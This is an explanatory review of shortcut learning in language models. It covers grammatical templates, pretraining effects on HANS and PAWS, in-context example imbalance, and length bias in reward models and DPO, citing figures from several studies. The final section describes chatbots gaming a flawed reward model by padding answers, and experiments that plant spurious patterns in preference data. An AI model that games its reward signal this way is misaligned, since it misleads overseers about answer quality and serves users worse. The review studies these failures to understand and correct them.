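The results fit this explanation. Instructions that made the original model favor ambiance more strongly also protected it better from learning the shortcut, with a correlation of 0.90 across the prompts that Wichers and colleagues tried. Instructions that named the wrong feature, such as food or shoe size, worked much worse, so a developer has to know what the shortcut is. Wrongly suspecting a shortcut may do little harm, though, because adding such instructions to data without the unwanted pattern did not significantly reduce performance in any of the four tasks they tested.

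### Grammar as a shortcut

The grammar of a question can also become a shortcut. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) call a sentence's sequence of parts of speech its syntactic template. The template of "Where is Paris located?" is an adverb, a verb, a name and a participle. If questions about countries usually have this template in training, a model can learn to answer with a country whenever the template appears. One model answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same template but makes no sense.

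Shaib and colleagues tested this under controlled conditions by fine-tuning OLMo-2 models on 21,606 factual statements. Each kind of fact had its own template. For example, statements about countries said that a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country. The table shows the share of statements that the instruction-tuned models completed correctly, first with the template for that kind of fact and then with a template for another kind.

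| Parameters | Original wording | Key words replaced by synonyms | Key words replaced by antonyms | Paraphrase with different grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.93 / 0.42 | 0.91 / 0.40 | 0.90 / 0.41 | 0.53 / 0.44 |
| 7 billion | 0.92 / 0.51 | 0.91 / 0.43 | 0.90 / 0.49 | 0.75 / 0.63 |
| 13 billion | 0.94 / 0.40 | 0.93 / 0.42 | 0.93 / 0.56 | 0.84 / 0.50 |

With the usual template, antonyms hardly lowered the scores, so the models made little use of the sentence's meaning. The largest model handled paraphrases much better than the smallest, but it did no better when the original wording came from another template. Random words in the right grammatical order usually lowered the scores, to between 0.13 and 0.27.

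These models clearly learned to associate grammar with subject matter, but it is less clear that this was a mistake. Shaib and colleagues deliberately kept the wording neutral, so only the template and the name of the person or thing indicated which fact to supply. For example, "France" is one of many reasonable ways to complete a sentence stating that Paris "shares an established relationship with" something. A better test of harm would state the relation in words and check whether an unsuitable template still misleads the model.

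They also examined models that other developers had trained, using tasks from a public collection of instructions. On Sentiment140, a set of tweets labeled for sentiment, replacing words with synonyms gave these scores:

| Model | Familiar templates | Other templates |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.33 | 0.33 |

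Of the four models, only OLMo-2 is known to have trained on these tasks. For all four, Shaib and colleagues counted a template as familiar if the model answered the original wording correctly, and as cross-domain if it answered incorrectly. A model that gets a prompt wrong will often still get it wrong after a few words are replaced with synonyms, whatever the reason for the error. The gap therefore shows that the models are sensitive to wording, but not that frequent templates in the training data caused this. The samples may also be very small, since all of Llama's Sentiment140 scores are multiples of one sixth or one ninth.

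### What pretraining changes

An older study helps to explain why a model might resist some shortcuts and not others. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) compared models on two tasks. The first was NLI, with HANS as the difficult test, and the second was deciding whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, with PAWS as the difficult test. Quora questions with identical words usually have the same meaning, but PAWS contains pairs whose words match and whose meanings differ, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" The table shows accuracy in percent.

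| Model | MultiNLI | HANS | Quora | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

Pretraining, larger models and more pretraining text all helped on HANS, but made little difference on PAWS.

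Tu and colleagues suspected that the pretrained models were learning from a few exceptions in the training data. MultiNLI has about 393,000 training pairs. In 727 of them, every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise but the premise doesn't entail the hypothesis. To test their suspicion, they removed more and more of the non-entailments, starting with those with the highest word overlap, and accuracy on HANS fell steadily. After they removed 6.4% of the training data, most pretrained models did no better than chance, like the model without pretraining. Removing the same number of random examples didn't have this effect.

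This is strong evidence that the exceptions matter. However, 6.4% of MultiNLI is about 25,000 pairs, and most of those are not perfect exceptions, so the models must also have learned from pairs with only fairly high overlap. Tu and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps a model generalize from rare patterns but doesn't let it extrapolate to patterns that are missing altogether.

The exceptions also take longer to learn. BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI stopped rising after about three passes through the data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until around the tenth. The loss on high-overlap non-entailments took more than 15 passes to approach zero. A developer who stops training when ordinary validation accuracy levels off may therefore stop too early.

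How many exceptions a model needs depends on the task. The Quora data contain 247 pairs with identical words and different meanings, which was apparently too few. When Tu and colleagues trained models on examples from the difficult tests, accuracy on HANS quickly reached 100%, but the models struggled to reach 90% on PAWS even with 11,990 examples. HANS sentences come from a handful of templates and average 9.2 words, while PAWS sentences average 20.7 words and are grammatically more complex. Training on related datasets at the same time improved results on the difficult tests, mainly because it helped the models generalize from the exceptions they had.

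The restaurant reviews contained no exceptions, yet the models resisted the shortcut more often than they followed it. This doesn't necessarily contradict Tu and colleagues. BERT had to learn what entailment means from the same data that contained the shortcut, while a model like Llama 3 Instruct can already rate a review before fine-tuning. If this explains the difference, large models should be most vulnerable on tasks that are new to them, such as applying one company's internal rules for sorting complaints, but none of these experiments tested that.

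### Shortcuts from examples in the prompt

People often use large language models without fine-tuning. They put a few solved examples in the prompt and add a new case, which is called in-context learning. This does not change the model's weights, so the examples affect only the answers to that prompt.

The examples in a prompt can still be imbalanced. If all the positive reviews in a prompt mention flowers and none of the negative ones do, a model may rate a new review as positive because it mentions flowers. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024), a survey of such cases, calls this an acquired shortcut. Class imbalance has a similar effect, because models tend to choose the answer that appears most often in the examples. They also tend to repeat answers from near the end of the prompt.

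Instinctive shortcuts, as the survey calls them, come from the model's earlier training. For example, researchers asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which every letter had been shifted by a fixed number of places in the alphabet. It was right at least half the time for the most common shifts (1, 3 and 13) and less than 3% of the time for all others. Better examples may not correct these shortcuts. According to the survey, models can keep labeling the relation between Bill Gates and Microsoft as "founder" even when the text describes him only as a visitor to one of its buildings.

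Song and colleagues report that larger models are more prone to both kinds of shortcut. One proposed explanation is that larger models are better at learning new rules from a prompt, including wrong ones.

*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) partly supports this. It tested models from 2023 and earlier on NLI pairs, without fine-tuning them. Two of the tests added statements that are always true and so shouldn't affect the answer. One added a phrase with a negation, such as "and green is not red", to the hypothesis. The other repeated a phrase like "and red is red" five times. The last three columns are for HANS pairs on which the heuristic is wrong. All figures are accuracy in percent.

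| Model | MultiNLI | Negation added | Repetition added | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6 | 54.3 | 67.4 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 80.0 |
| Gemini-Pro | 76.2 | 53.1 | 56.2 | 97.7 | 48.6 | 47.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.7 | 39.8 | 43.3 | 83.8 | 58.3 | 40.2 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 57.7 | 52.4 | 53.9 | 40.7 | 53.8 | 34.9 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B, three examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 45.2 | 53.7 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 1.6 |

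GPT-4 avoided the lexical overlap heuristic completely, whereas BERT had followed it on most such pairs. (HANS had been public for years, so GPT-4 may have seen some of it in training.)

Adding a negation lowered GPT-4's score by 31 points, but adding a phrase without a negation also lowered it by 18. Strange additions evidently hurt its performance in general, so the old shortcut from "not" to contradiction may explain only part of the 31-point drop. A model may also reasonably answer "neutral" when the premise is about dogs and the hypothesis mentions colors.

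Model size alone is a poor predictor of performance on HANS. With three examples in the prompt, Llama 2 70B labeled nearly every pair an entailment. Llama 2 7B did so much less often and got 75.3% of the lexical overlap pairs right, which fits the pattern Song and colleagues describe. Without examples, the 70B model did about as well as the 7B model on lexical overlap and better on the other two heuristics. GPT-4 did far better than any version of Llama 2.

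Asking a model to reason step by step helped in some cases and hurt in others. With examples in the prompt, it raised GPT-4's accuracy on the negation test from 49.7% to 67.3%, while accuracy on MultiNLI hardly changed. Without examples, it lowered GPT-4's accuracy on the subsequence pairs from 73.5% to 61.3%. Neither this study nor Shaib and colleagues' newer tests included later models that produce long chains of reasoning by default, so neither shows whether those models rely less on shortcuts.

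### Length and formatting in preference data

Shortcuts can also arise in the pairs of preferred and rejected answers that train reward models. Such a model gives each answer a score *r*, and the difference between two scores determines how likely the first answer is to be preferred:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma(r_a - r_b), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

Training minimizes −log *P* for the preferred answers, which is the logistic loss with the difference in scores as the margin.

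Suppose people always prefer the more complete of two answers, and the more complete answer is also the longer one in 800 of 1,000 pairs. A reward model that uses only length picks the preferred answer 80% of the time. Its loss is lowest when it gives the longer answer a bonus of ln(800/200) = 1.39 points, because σ(1.39) = 0.8. A chatbot can then raise its score by 1.39 points by padding an answer.

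The next stage of training makes this worse. Developers train the chatbot to score higher with the reward model, so it will tend to produce whatever the reward model overrates. While a toxicity classifier with a shortcut makes mistakes on whatever comments it happens to receive, training shifts the chatbot's answers toward the cases the reward model gets wrong. Padded answers that were rare in the preference data can then become the norm.

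Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the separate reward model and trains the chatbot on the pairs directly. If π(*y*) is the probability the chatbot gives to an answer and π₀(*y*) is the probability before this training, the loss for a preferred answer *w* and a rejected answer *l* is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right)$$

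where β controls how strongly the preferences count. The loss depends only on how the two answers differ in this respect, so the same 800 pairs would push the chatbot toward longer answers.

The corrections resemble those for classifiers. Developers could keep 200 pairs of each kind, which discards 60% of the data, or count each of the 200 exceptions four times. They could also subtract a penalty for length from the reward. In the example, a penalty of 1.39 points for the longer answer would cancel the bonus. But if a reward model also recognizes completeness, too large a penalty would score complete answers too low because they are long. The right correction also varies with the data, since length can also be associated with rejection, as in part of the benchmark that Ravuru and Srivastava analyzed. Edited pairs, as in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, avoid a fixed penalty because people decide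 for each feature which answer should win.

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared how planted shortcuts affect three training methods: ordinary fine-tuning on preferred answers, DPO, and KTO, which learns from answers marked as good or bad. In one dataset, an irrelevant date appeared only in the preferred answers to questions about a document. They planted nine such patterns in either 10% or 90% of the training data, then trained Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters.

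More contaminated data often lowered accuracy, though some results improved slightly. Accuracy fell most clearly when every preferred answer in the planted examples was "no answer". With planted words or dates in the document task, ordinary fine-tuning scored about 0.40 to 0.48, while DPO and KTO scored about 0.30 to 0.34. The researchers suggest that the preference methods give too much weight to words that separate good answers from bad ones. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't use the rejected answers, so a model trained this way can learn to insert dates but can't learn that dates distinguish the better answer. In arithmetic, however, DPO and KTO did better than ordinary fine-tuning.

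It is hard to rank the methods by robustness from these scores, because a method can score higher by teaching the task better, even if its models learn the shortcut just as much. Shuieh and colleagues also had no training set without the planted pattern, so they couldn't measure how much the shortcut itself hurt performance. They cite earlier work in which preference training mainly taught models to write longer answers, but they did not test length or formatting. Their results support the idea that models can learn shortcuts from preference training, but can't show how strongly the reward models of 2026 favor long or heavily formatted answers.
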